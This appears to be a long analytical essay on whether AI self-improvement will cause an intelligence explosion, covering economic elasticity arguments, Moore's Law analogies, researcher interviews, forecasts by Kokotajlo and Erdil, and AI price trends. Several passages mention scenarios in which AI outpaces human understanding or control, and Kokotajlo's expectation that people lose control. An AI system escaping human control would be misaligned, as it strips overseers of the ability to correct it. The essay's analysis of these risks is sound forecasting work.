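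Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed. On harder problems, the benefit of extra agents shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Those figures could mean that the extra thinking was of little use, or that the researchers had run out of chips to run experiments on. Either would slow AI self-improvement, but more chips would fix only the second problem. The result that fits Naam's argument least well is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came from a swarm of about 10,000 agents. It shows that a swarm can solve a very hard problem, though it is less clear whether a few dozen agents with more time would have solved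 it too.

### When a falling price shrinks a market

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would soon far outstrip human reasoning. Quiggin thought little of most of the book but took its appeal to Moore's Law seriously. He argued that what mattered was how much more computing people would buy as it got cheaper. He had made the same argument a few months earlier in *Elasticity and progress* (2005), a post about whether technological progress was slowing down.

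Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose an economy spends £1,000, including £100 on 100 hours of some kind of mental work at £1 an hour. The price then halves to 50p. If people now buy 150 hours, they get more mental work but spend only £75 on it, so its share of their spending falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 and it matters less to the economy. The table continues the example through ten halvings, with two other responses for comparison.

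| Hours bought each time the price halves | Elasticity | Spending after one halving | Spending after ten | Hours bought after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 1.5-fold | 0.58 | £75 | £5.63 | 5,767 |
| Double | 1 | £100 | £100 | 102,400 |
| Rise 2.5-fold | 1.32 | £125 | £931 | 953,674 |

In the top row, people end up using 58 times as much mental work as before, but spending on it has nearly vanished from the economic accounts. In the bottom row, spending on it would equal 93 per cent of everything the economy originally spent. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI. At that rate, ten halvings take less than three years, though no elasticity is likely to stay constant through such a large change.

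Quiggin described the same two futures for computing. If the elasticity is below one, computers go on doing much the same things, very fast and almost free. Their contribution to growth shrinks to nothing, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above one, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each industry then improves as fast as computing does. This had already happened in communications. After decades of productivity growth at 4 or 5 per cent a year, technical progress in the parts that could go digital jumped to about 70 per cent a year around 1990. Quiggin wrote that a few years of such progress across the whole economy "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant".

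Ordinary growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. One reason it might stay there, he suggested, is that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing.

In 2005 Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he realised it already contained the analysis he wanted for AI. A month later he posted it again as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), with a new preface in which he says that for decades the elasticity has been so close to one that IT's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. He thinks superintelligent agents could grow to take over the economy, or AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave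 others largely alone. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present, and links to a chart on Paul Kedrosky's website about spending on tokens levelling off, but says that "no one can tell for sure".

Readers had challenged the argument when Quiggin first posted it, in September 2005, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. One of them, vinc, argued that computing had spread from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to everybody's car and phone, so its share of the economy must have grown fast and the elasticity must be above one. Whether it is above one seems to depend on which decades one counts.

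A bigger problem is that an elasticity describes how people buy a familiar good. An AI that can do a whole job is a different product from one that drafts emails, and demand for it could soar even after demand for email drafting had levelled off. A good can also have a large effect while taking a small share of spending. Households, for example, spend very little on light but would hardly manage without it. An AI could in principle be both godlike and nearly free, in which case it would barely show up in the top row of the table. Quiggin's argument is useful for judging whether the data centres will pay for themselves, but of little use for judging how capable the AI they run could become.

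### AI as a normal technology

Quiggin waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, though anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes. A reader of his draft pointed out that the cause of the delay was legal. He could have had the book much sooner if it had had a local publisher or if he had had the right to download a copy.

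Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on delays of this kind, where the technology works but the arrangements around it lag behind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because there are separate limits on how fast people can invent methods, turn them into products and adopt them. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this would hold even if AI improved itself, because benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it.

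Narayanan expanded on the argument in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* Writing code, he says, was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, testing, maintaining the product and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI eliminated the 10 days of coding in a 30-day project, the project would still take 20 days. Narayanan thinks the other parts may even grow. His group also tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A tool that works on the same 70 per cent of tasks every time is much more useful to a company than one that fails unpredictably on 30 per cent of attempts at any task.

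When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it expected self-improvement to take off within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that hospitals and courts still rely on decades-old statistical methods for high-stakes predictions. The group accuses them of looking only at the most cautious users, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had also used self-driving cars as an example, because safety concerns stretched their development over two decades. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how little current AI learns from each hour of experience, and that could improve.

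The figure for doctors is good evidence that AI spreads quickly as an adviser, but not that hospitals have reorganised themselves around it, which is the stage Narayanan expects to take decades. The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about the AI companies, which face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone, and start using each new model at once. Slow adoption elsewhere could hold down economic growth for a generation without slowing the research loop. Defenders of the "normal technology" view therefore need a separate reason to think that the loop will fall short of expectations.

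### Five places where the chain could break

Narayanan gave several such reasons in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work its models were doing. Some readers thought the chart showed the beginning of an intelligence explosion, and Narayanan responded with his chain of steps from delegating tasks to an explosion.

A delegated task isn't fully automated if somebody still has to supervise it. The highest level on Anthropic's chart, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. Even if AI automated every task, people might still have to do the work between tasks. Narayanan uses software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and companies would make their own software instead of buying it. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. Narayanan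 reports that they ship somewhat faster, but it's unclear whether users are better off, and engineers complain of burnout and code that is hard to maintain.

Automating research may also fail to speed up progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, a pattern Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox. He thinks AI could make it worse, because researchers who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas.

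Even if progress does speed up, a company might announce recursive self-improvement when its AI had only tried thousands of small changes to a design and kept the ones that helped. In his lecture, Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", an automated search for the best settings, which researchers have done for years. Replacing the ingenuity of everyone who works on AI would be a much larger achievement. He expects self-improvement to do well on qualities a computer can check, such as speed, and poorly on creativity. Besides the transformer, Patel cites reasoning models as a counterexample. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers built them for school mathematics and simple coding problems, and they then proved useful in many other fields.

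Even real self-improvement might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because some obstacles lie outside any laboratory. Developing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of people. Chaos makes an exact weather forecast a year ahead impossible, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks have limits like this and that people are already close to them.

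The chain has five weak points, but if each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would hold about one time in three, which is a very high probability for an event of this size. Narayanan himself says that the software precedent guarantees nothing. He also wants people to stay in the process so that they keep control, and he welcomes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Some of the links may therefore hold only because people decide that they should, and a rival company could decide otherwise.

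### Chips never did the chip designers' thinking

One objection to all the comparisons with computing is that Moore's Law improved the designers' tools but not the designers themselves. Brett Bellmore, one of Quiggin's readers, raised this in a comment on the 2005 post. He argued that the intelligence of human engineers was limiting technological progress, which would spike only when AI tools could improve themselves.

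In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that chips would then double in power every 19 or 17 months, respectively, instead of every 18. Better computers helped the engineers, but a lack of computing power wasn't the main limit on their progress.

If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they design, and had robots fast enough to keep up, the first doubling would still take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work would take 9 calendar months, and the 18 months after that would take four and a half. All the doublings would fit into three years if no physical limit intervened. Chips from six doublings ahead would hardly matter to human engineers, but they would make these engineers work 64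 times faster. If chip-making stalled in 2020 for what the engineers experienced as ten years, everyone else would wait about two weeks.

A commenter objected that engineers in 2008 couldn't have simulated their designs on machines from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that they would have linked many old machines together at modest cost. He admitted he was guessing about Intel's work, but his main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. During fifty years of Moore's Law, calculation got cheaper while people still did the thinking behind it, so that history can't show what happens when thinking gets cheaper too. Felten's ten-billion-fold gain came while people had to supply every idea about how to use it.

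Hanson noticed in the comments that the scenario itself leaves out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. A loop in which each part helps the next doesn't have to speed up. The robots are also a large assumption, because a real chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think. And the arithmetic works only if every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needs three times as much as the last, the doublings take 18 months, then 27, then about 40, even though the engineers think twice as fast after each one. The loop slows down even with machines doing all the thinking. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop with poor enough returns would behave like this. Chip research did get much harder as chips improved, so the case for merely cheaper thinking can hold even if the analogy with Moore's Law fails, provided that AI research gets harder faster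 than AI gets better at doing it.

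## Views between the two

In a preface to Naam's essay, Noah Smith called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion, because the case against one depends on many assumptions and the only real test is to wait. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. He doubted that the answer would make much practical difference, because AI already outdoes people in many respects and will probably soon be "strongly superhuman in most or all dimensions".

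By November, Smith's doubts had grown, and he suspected that discussions of AI safety in San Francisco were focused on the wrong questions. Almost all the ones he came across were about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether companies should slow down or pause to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Smith has a point about anything that depends only on how capable AI eventually becomes. If machines are going to outdo people at nearly all work, a country needs some plan for how its citizens will earn a living, whether this happens in 2028 or in 2040. But the AI he describes would be superhuman in most respects, not all, so it would fall short of even the lowest grade of godlike, which requires beating the best human in every field. Smith also assumes that ordinary progress will continue for another fourteen years. Naam argues that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially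 more resources, so if investors stopped paying in 2030, Smith could be wrong about 2040.

### What speed changes

If AI progress ran at twenty times its present pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after forty years' worth of progress at today's pace. A developer with a six-month lead would be ahead of its nearest rival by ten years' worth. The rival would reach the same point six months later, but the leader could do a great deal in the meantime.

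Some AI researchers worry about both problems. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and six feared that whoever automated AI research first could pull away from everybody else. A company could protect such a lead by keeping its best research models to itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for secrecy, 17 of the 25. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the computing itself than by selling it to customers.

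Speed also matters because making AI safe may take a fixed number of years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States leads China by far less than that, so the group thinks such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. If AI took until 2040 to become superintelligent anyway, governments and researchers would get many of those years without having to negotiate for them, though they might waste them. Still, a government that expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 should act very differently from one that expects the same AI in 2040, so Smith's argument is much more useful for predicting what AI will eventually become than for deciding policy.

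### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two people who gave numerical estimates in the dispute over speed. Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot.

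| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion to AI better than any human expert before 2029 | above 50% | around 20% |
| Automation | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | median of 2040 for full automation |
| What 2027 will bring | superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

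Most of the gap comes from the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI by many orders of magnitude before progress stalls, using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies giving this a high probability.

Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that progress will speed up a lot once AI research is fully automated. Current AI systems need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, but he expects weaknesses like this to "melt away" relatively quickly.

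Kokotajlo's forecast requires at least that companies automate AI research before 2029 and that progress then accelerates enormously. He would reach 50 per cent for the pair if he thought the first step about 71 per cent likely, and the second equally likely once the first had happened. Erdil would reach his 20 per cent with about 45 per cent for each. The two men could therefore disagree fairly mildly about each step and still have overall forecasts this different.

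Both have moved their forecasts earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole group, which includes Kokotajlo, moved their forecasts to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. It was published in a hurry and warns that the modelling might contain errors. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Because a single report can move these forecasts by a year or more, later evidence could easily move them back.

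In 2025 Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. His current median for "full automation", which may mean roughly the same thing, is about five years earlier.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely. Even a 20 per cent chance is high enough that society needs a workable plan, and neither thinks one exists. Both also think it makes no sense to antagonise China if a global treaty may be necessary. They disagree about how well AI systems would treat people once the systems outnumber and outthink them, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

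Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for full automation is also hard to reconcile with Smith's claim about that year. If full automation has only an even chance of arriving by then, AI in 2040 could look godlike in mathematics and still need people for much ordinary work.

### Many minds instead of one

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect machine intelligence to become radically more powerful. But they think the common picture of how this will happen, in which a single mind bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". All three work with a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence.

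Evans and colleagues argue partly from history. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Each of these "intelligence explosions" came from a new way of combining minds, and Evans and colleagues expect the next one to come from another.

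Their other evidence comes from an earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found that the models work through hard problems in something like a debate, in which different points of view question and check one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but the behaviour becomes more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers. By prompting and amplifying the debate, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard reasoning tasks.

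Evans and colleagues expect the same pattern on a vast scale, with intelligence growing "like a city" as eight billion people work alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent facing a hard problem would split into copies, give each a part of the work and combine the results.

Evans and colleagues therefore doubt that billions of agents can be kept safe by the current method, in which developers correct a model using human feedback, much as a parent corrects a child. They want institutions with well-defined roles instead. A court works because everyone knows what a judge and an attorney must do, whoever holds the post. AI systems in government and in companies would check each other. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

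But one developer could still get far ahead of the others even if its AI were a society of minds rather than a single one, because it could own all of them. A debate inside a reasoning model takes place in a single system that one company trained and can copy. OpenAI ran all of the 10,000 or so agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The argument also leaves open how capable AI could eventually become. If groups are clever because their members see things differently, a million copies of one model may gain much less from working together than a million people would. But people took generations to build the institutions that made them collectively smarter, while an agent can copy itself immediately. Evans and colleagues, like Hanson, give good reasons to doubt that one isolated AI would outgrow the world, but a society of AI systems might still become godlike.

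### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, which Field and colleagues defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of them through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. They asked how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, what the risks were and what governments should do.

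Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. One researcher at a frontier company objected to describing self-improvement as something that isn't happening today but that somebody will one day get working, because it seemed "much more gradual".

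The most common constraint was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, while five researchers mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad, which is difficult even for people with decades of experience.

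Researchers' views differed most clearly by employer. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anybody who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

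Some company researchers said that firm believers often leave academia to join frontier companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that these companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, makes a related argument from what he calls a moderate's position. He thinks the competitive culture of the San Francisco AI scene amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. Company researchers could well both know more than outsiders and share a bias, and 25 interviews can't separate the effects of the two on their views.

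They can't show how common each view is among AI researchers either, and Field and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The sample wasn't random, and somebody who finds the subject silly has little reason to give up an hour to discuss it. The lead author developed the categories for the answers alone and used Claude to sort people's positions for the charts. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose plans the participants were discussing.

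The answers are also more than a year old. When the interviewers asked what would change people's minds, five researchers named demonstrations of ability, such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of new algorithms. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so some of the doubters might answer differently today.

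## What Moore's Law shows about a technology that helps improve itself

Chip-making is probably the best-documented case of a technology that helps to build its own successor. Engineers use today's computers to design and test the next generation of chips, which then go into the computers used to design the generation after that. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly three-million-fold increase, but the doublings didn't get closer together. People who expect AI to make thinking cheaper see a feedback loop that ran for decades without runaway growth, while those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that computers only assisted the humans who had the ideas.

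### The 2008 argument over Intel's computers

Tim Tyler, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, argued that Moore's Law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered him in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and proposed testing the claim by imagining Intel's engineers with much older or newer computers.

If the loop were strong, engineers stuck with computers from 1998 would add only about as many transistors a year as engineers did in 1998. Engineers given sealed computers from 2018 would double chip power every 1.8 months, instead of every 18, until their chips matched the ones in those computers. Yudkowsky thought both predictions were far off and expected the pace to hardly change.

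If better computers greatly sped up chip research, this feedback loop would have set the pace of that research and could explain why chips improved exponentially. Something else must explain the exponential improvement if the loop was weak. Yudkowsky suggested that the market might value computing power logarithmically, so that Intel spent just enough to achieve a certain percentage improvement.

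A reader called Jed, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area for two years, told Yudkowsky that more computing power did speed up progress, probably almost in proportion. The slowest signal routes on a chip limit how fast it can run, and engineers find them by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let engineers leave a smaller safety margin, but a shortage of computing power usually limited the simulations. Intel couldn't make up for this by linking more old machines together, because few programmers could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

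When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed guessed that engineers would get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. His guess was about designing chips, whereas Moore's Law is about how many transistors fit on one. That number depends on the manufacturing process, and improving the process takes physical experiments that faster computers mostly can't speed up. Jed conservatively assumed that faster computers would have no effect on manufacturing improvements. He expected Intel to use the extra computing on more radical designs, which would get more work out of the same number of transistors. So his guess about design could be right even if Yudkowsky was roughly right about Moore's Law.

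Tyler thought the test was too narrow. He agreed that Intel's chips did little for productivity inside Intel, but said they also helped the people who wrote Intel's software tools, designed its monitors and put useful information on the internet. Taking new computers away from Intel alone would leave most of that feedback loop intact. This is a good objection to the experiment, but it doesn't show that the wider loop was strong enough to speed anything up.

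The steady doubling of Moore's Law doesn't show how much computers helped improve chips. They might have helped very little, or they might have helped enormously while the work got harder at a matching rate. Nobody has run an experiment to find out, but the closest thing to one came when single processors stopped getting much faster and Intel began putting several on each chip. One reader argued that if progress had depended on faster single processors, Moore's Law should then either falter or, if parallel software worked well, speed up because Intel could spend more to advance faster. It would be a coincidence if parallel software improved at just the rate needed to keep the old pace. Jed expected Intel to keep most of its pace anyway. Transistor counts kept rising at about the old rate for several years, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view that computing power wasn't the main limit.

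### Eighteen times the researchers

Moore's Law was due partly to the growing number of people working on chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Their method starts from an identity:

growth rate of chip density = research productivity × number of researchers

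A doubling every two years is a constant growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If that rate stays constant while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls to one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

Researchers are hard to count. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to find how many such people the money could have hired. Their number of "researchers" therefore measures spending, on equipment as well as people. Many of the companies also did other research, so the economists used patents to estimate the share devoted to semiconductors. At Intel, for example, the share of patents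 in semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010.

The result depends on what counts as chip research. The narrowest measure for the whole industry gives an 8-fold fall in productivity from 1971 to 2014, and the broadest gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but this is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, and the rest of the industry was also improving chips.

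Large teams also duplicate each other's work, so 18 times the researchers may not have meant 18 times the useful effort. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth rate of research effort, an adjustment they call extreme. Even then, productivity would have fallen about fourfold. They also assumed that the pace of Moore's Law was constant, so if it was already slowing by 2014, productivity fell by more than they estimated.

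Their baseline figure means that research productivity halved about every ten years. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and each doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years. This assumes that the difficulty of the next step depended only on how dense chips already were. Moore's Law held steady because companies kept increasing their research budgets. Bloom and colleagues note that people in the industry often treated the next doubling as a target, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that Intel spent what it took to deliver a certain improvement.

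These figures already include the help researchers got from better computers. If that help had offset the growing difficulty, the number of researchers needed for a doubling would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose 18-fold. When people supply the ideas and machines only help, a field can need more people every year even as its machines get vastly better.

### Chips were an easy field

The 18-fold figure is large mainly because chips improved so much, not because chip research is unusually hard. Bloom and colleagues also estimate how quickly research gets harder for a given amount of progress. They measure this with an elasticity, β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1 per cent rise in what the research improves. For chips, β is only 0.2. The last column below, calculated from β, shows how much research it takes to keep the same percentage growth rate after output has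 doubled.

| What the research improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Research needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Cotton yields | 3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | 7.3% | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |

(The crop figures count only research on more efficient seeds.)

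Each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 15 per cent harder, and the industry went through more than 21 doublings. Density grew about five times as fast as research effort. Corn yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but sustaining that growth took a far larger increase in effort, relative to the progress made, than it did for chips.

This weakens the case for merely cheaper thinking, which relies heavily on ideas getting harder to find. In Yudkowsky's other scenario, the engineers run on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The second needs 15 per cent more work from engineers who think twice as fast, so it takes a little over 10 months, and the third takes about 6. All the doublings would then fit into about three and a half years, instead of the three years they would take if the research didn't get harder. On these figures, the growing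 difficulty of chip research would hardly have slowed progress if chips had been doing the research.

This calculation, like Yudkowsky's, depends on factories speeding up along with the engineers, and AI research may not have the same β as chip research. If its β is closer to that of corn research, progress could soon become very slow even with a large workforce of artificial researchers. The chip record shows only that a loop can stay steady when people provide the ideas, and chips' low β is a reason not to assume that it would stay steady without them.

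### The price of a transistor and the price of a right answer

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said Moore's Law had changed the world by doubling every 18 months, and called AI's trend "unbelievably stronger".

Roodman and Bye measured a slightly faster fall in the price of AI, 13-fold per year. That is about 3.7 doublings, which would take about 7.4 years under Moore's Law at one doubling every two years. By their own comparison, the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing and four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

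One example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent with a new OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics tests but only 7- to 10-fold on games.

Other researchers get slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. The slowest rate is from Zhu (2026), who estimated in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of constant ability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an ability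 score for each model to build a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. The table puts these rates on one scale.

| What the series tracks | Improvement per year | Time for a 13-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, with one doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 7.4 years |
| AI list prices per token, at constant ability | 1.7-fold | 5 years |
| Price of a given benchmark score, 2025 estimate | 5- to 10-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 years |
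| Price of a given benchmark score, 2026 estimate | 13-fold | 1 year |

On Zhu's index, AI barely outpaces Moore's Law. A doubling every two years corresponds to a yearly fall of 29 per cent, which is within the index's uncertainty range of about 10 to 59 per cent.

Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, so their figure suits a buyer who is happy with last year's ability and switches models as soon as a cheaper one appears. Zhu instead averages over the whole market, including expensive models that people still buy. Most new models are priced close to the models they surpass, so buyers get much of the improvement as greater ability rather than lower prices. The average list price of the models in the index rose slightly over the 19 months. Half of the fall in the quality-adjusted price came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1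 and GPT-5 nano came out. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

### What a fixed score leaves out

People who pay for AI usually want a completed task, such as a diagnosis or a working program, rather than an answer to an exam question. Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks at a constant level of ability and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This isn't strong evidence against a fall, because the task was itself a fixed set of tests and Zhu had to apply each model's token count from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

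The same score may not reflect the same ability over time, because public exam questions can end up in the text that developers train new models on. A small, cheap model may then score well partly because the answers were in its training data. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that tie the ability scale together and found signs consistent with this in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of the statistical methods. The same problem could affect any price series that uses GPQA Diamond or another public test, but the series in the table differ too much in method to tell how much of the gap this explains.

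Better hardware accounts for part of the price fall. Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work, compares two of Nvidia's AI chips, the P100 from 2016 and the recent GB300. After inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Over nine years, that is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. Even if AI companies passed all of it on to their customers, cutting prices 13-fold a year would require another ninefold yearly improvement, which has to come from better algorithms, smaller models and competition.

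Some of the fall in price also reflects costs that buyers don't see. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which lowers the price of each answer but not necessarily the total cost, including training. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so customers may be paying less than their answers cost. But subsidies can't explain much of a trend this steep. A company that started selling at a tenth of its costs would cut its price tenfold once, less than one year's fall at the measured rate. To keep the trend going, it would have to increase the subsidy every year.

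The comparison with Moore's Law also slightly understates progress in computing, because Moore's Law covers only hardware, while the price of AI also reflects better software. Programmers found better algorithms for ordinary computing problems too, so the cost of solving a fixed problem often fell faster than the cost of a transistor.

Altman's "unbelievably stronger" is therefore a reasonable description of how fast existing levels of AI ability get cheaper, but a poor guide to progress beyond them. A 13-fold fall in the price of last year's ability would be what the cheaper-thinking camp expects, only faster. It would not show how quickly the best systems improve, which the godlike view depends on.

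### How Moore's Law slowed

Moore's Law ended gradually. The speed of microprocessors on standard software tests rose very rapidly in the late 1990s, but the gains shrank dramatically after 2000. By 2008, as Yudkowsky remarked in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the speed of single processors had flatlined. Transistor counts kept climbing, but a program written for one processor no longer ran much faster on a new computer. To speed it up, programmers had to split the work among several processors, which many programs don't allow.

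*Eroom's law strikes again* reports that the research needed for each doubling of processing power also cost more than the last, even after inflation. A small part of the increase comes from researchers' salaries, which rise with wages in the rest of the economy. Most of it comes from diminishing returns to improving an already very complex technology.

Official statistics made the slowdown look worse than it was. Zhu cites work by Byrne and colleagues on microprocessors, whose makers stopped cutting the list prices of existing chips as they aged. The official index compared each chip's price only with its own earlier price, so it missed much of the improvement that came with new chips. The same method applied to AI misses most of the fall in prices that Zhu found.

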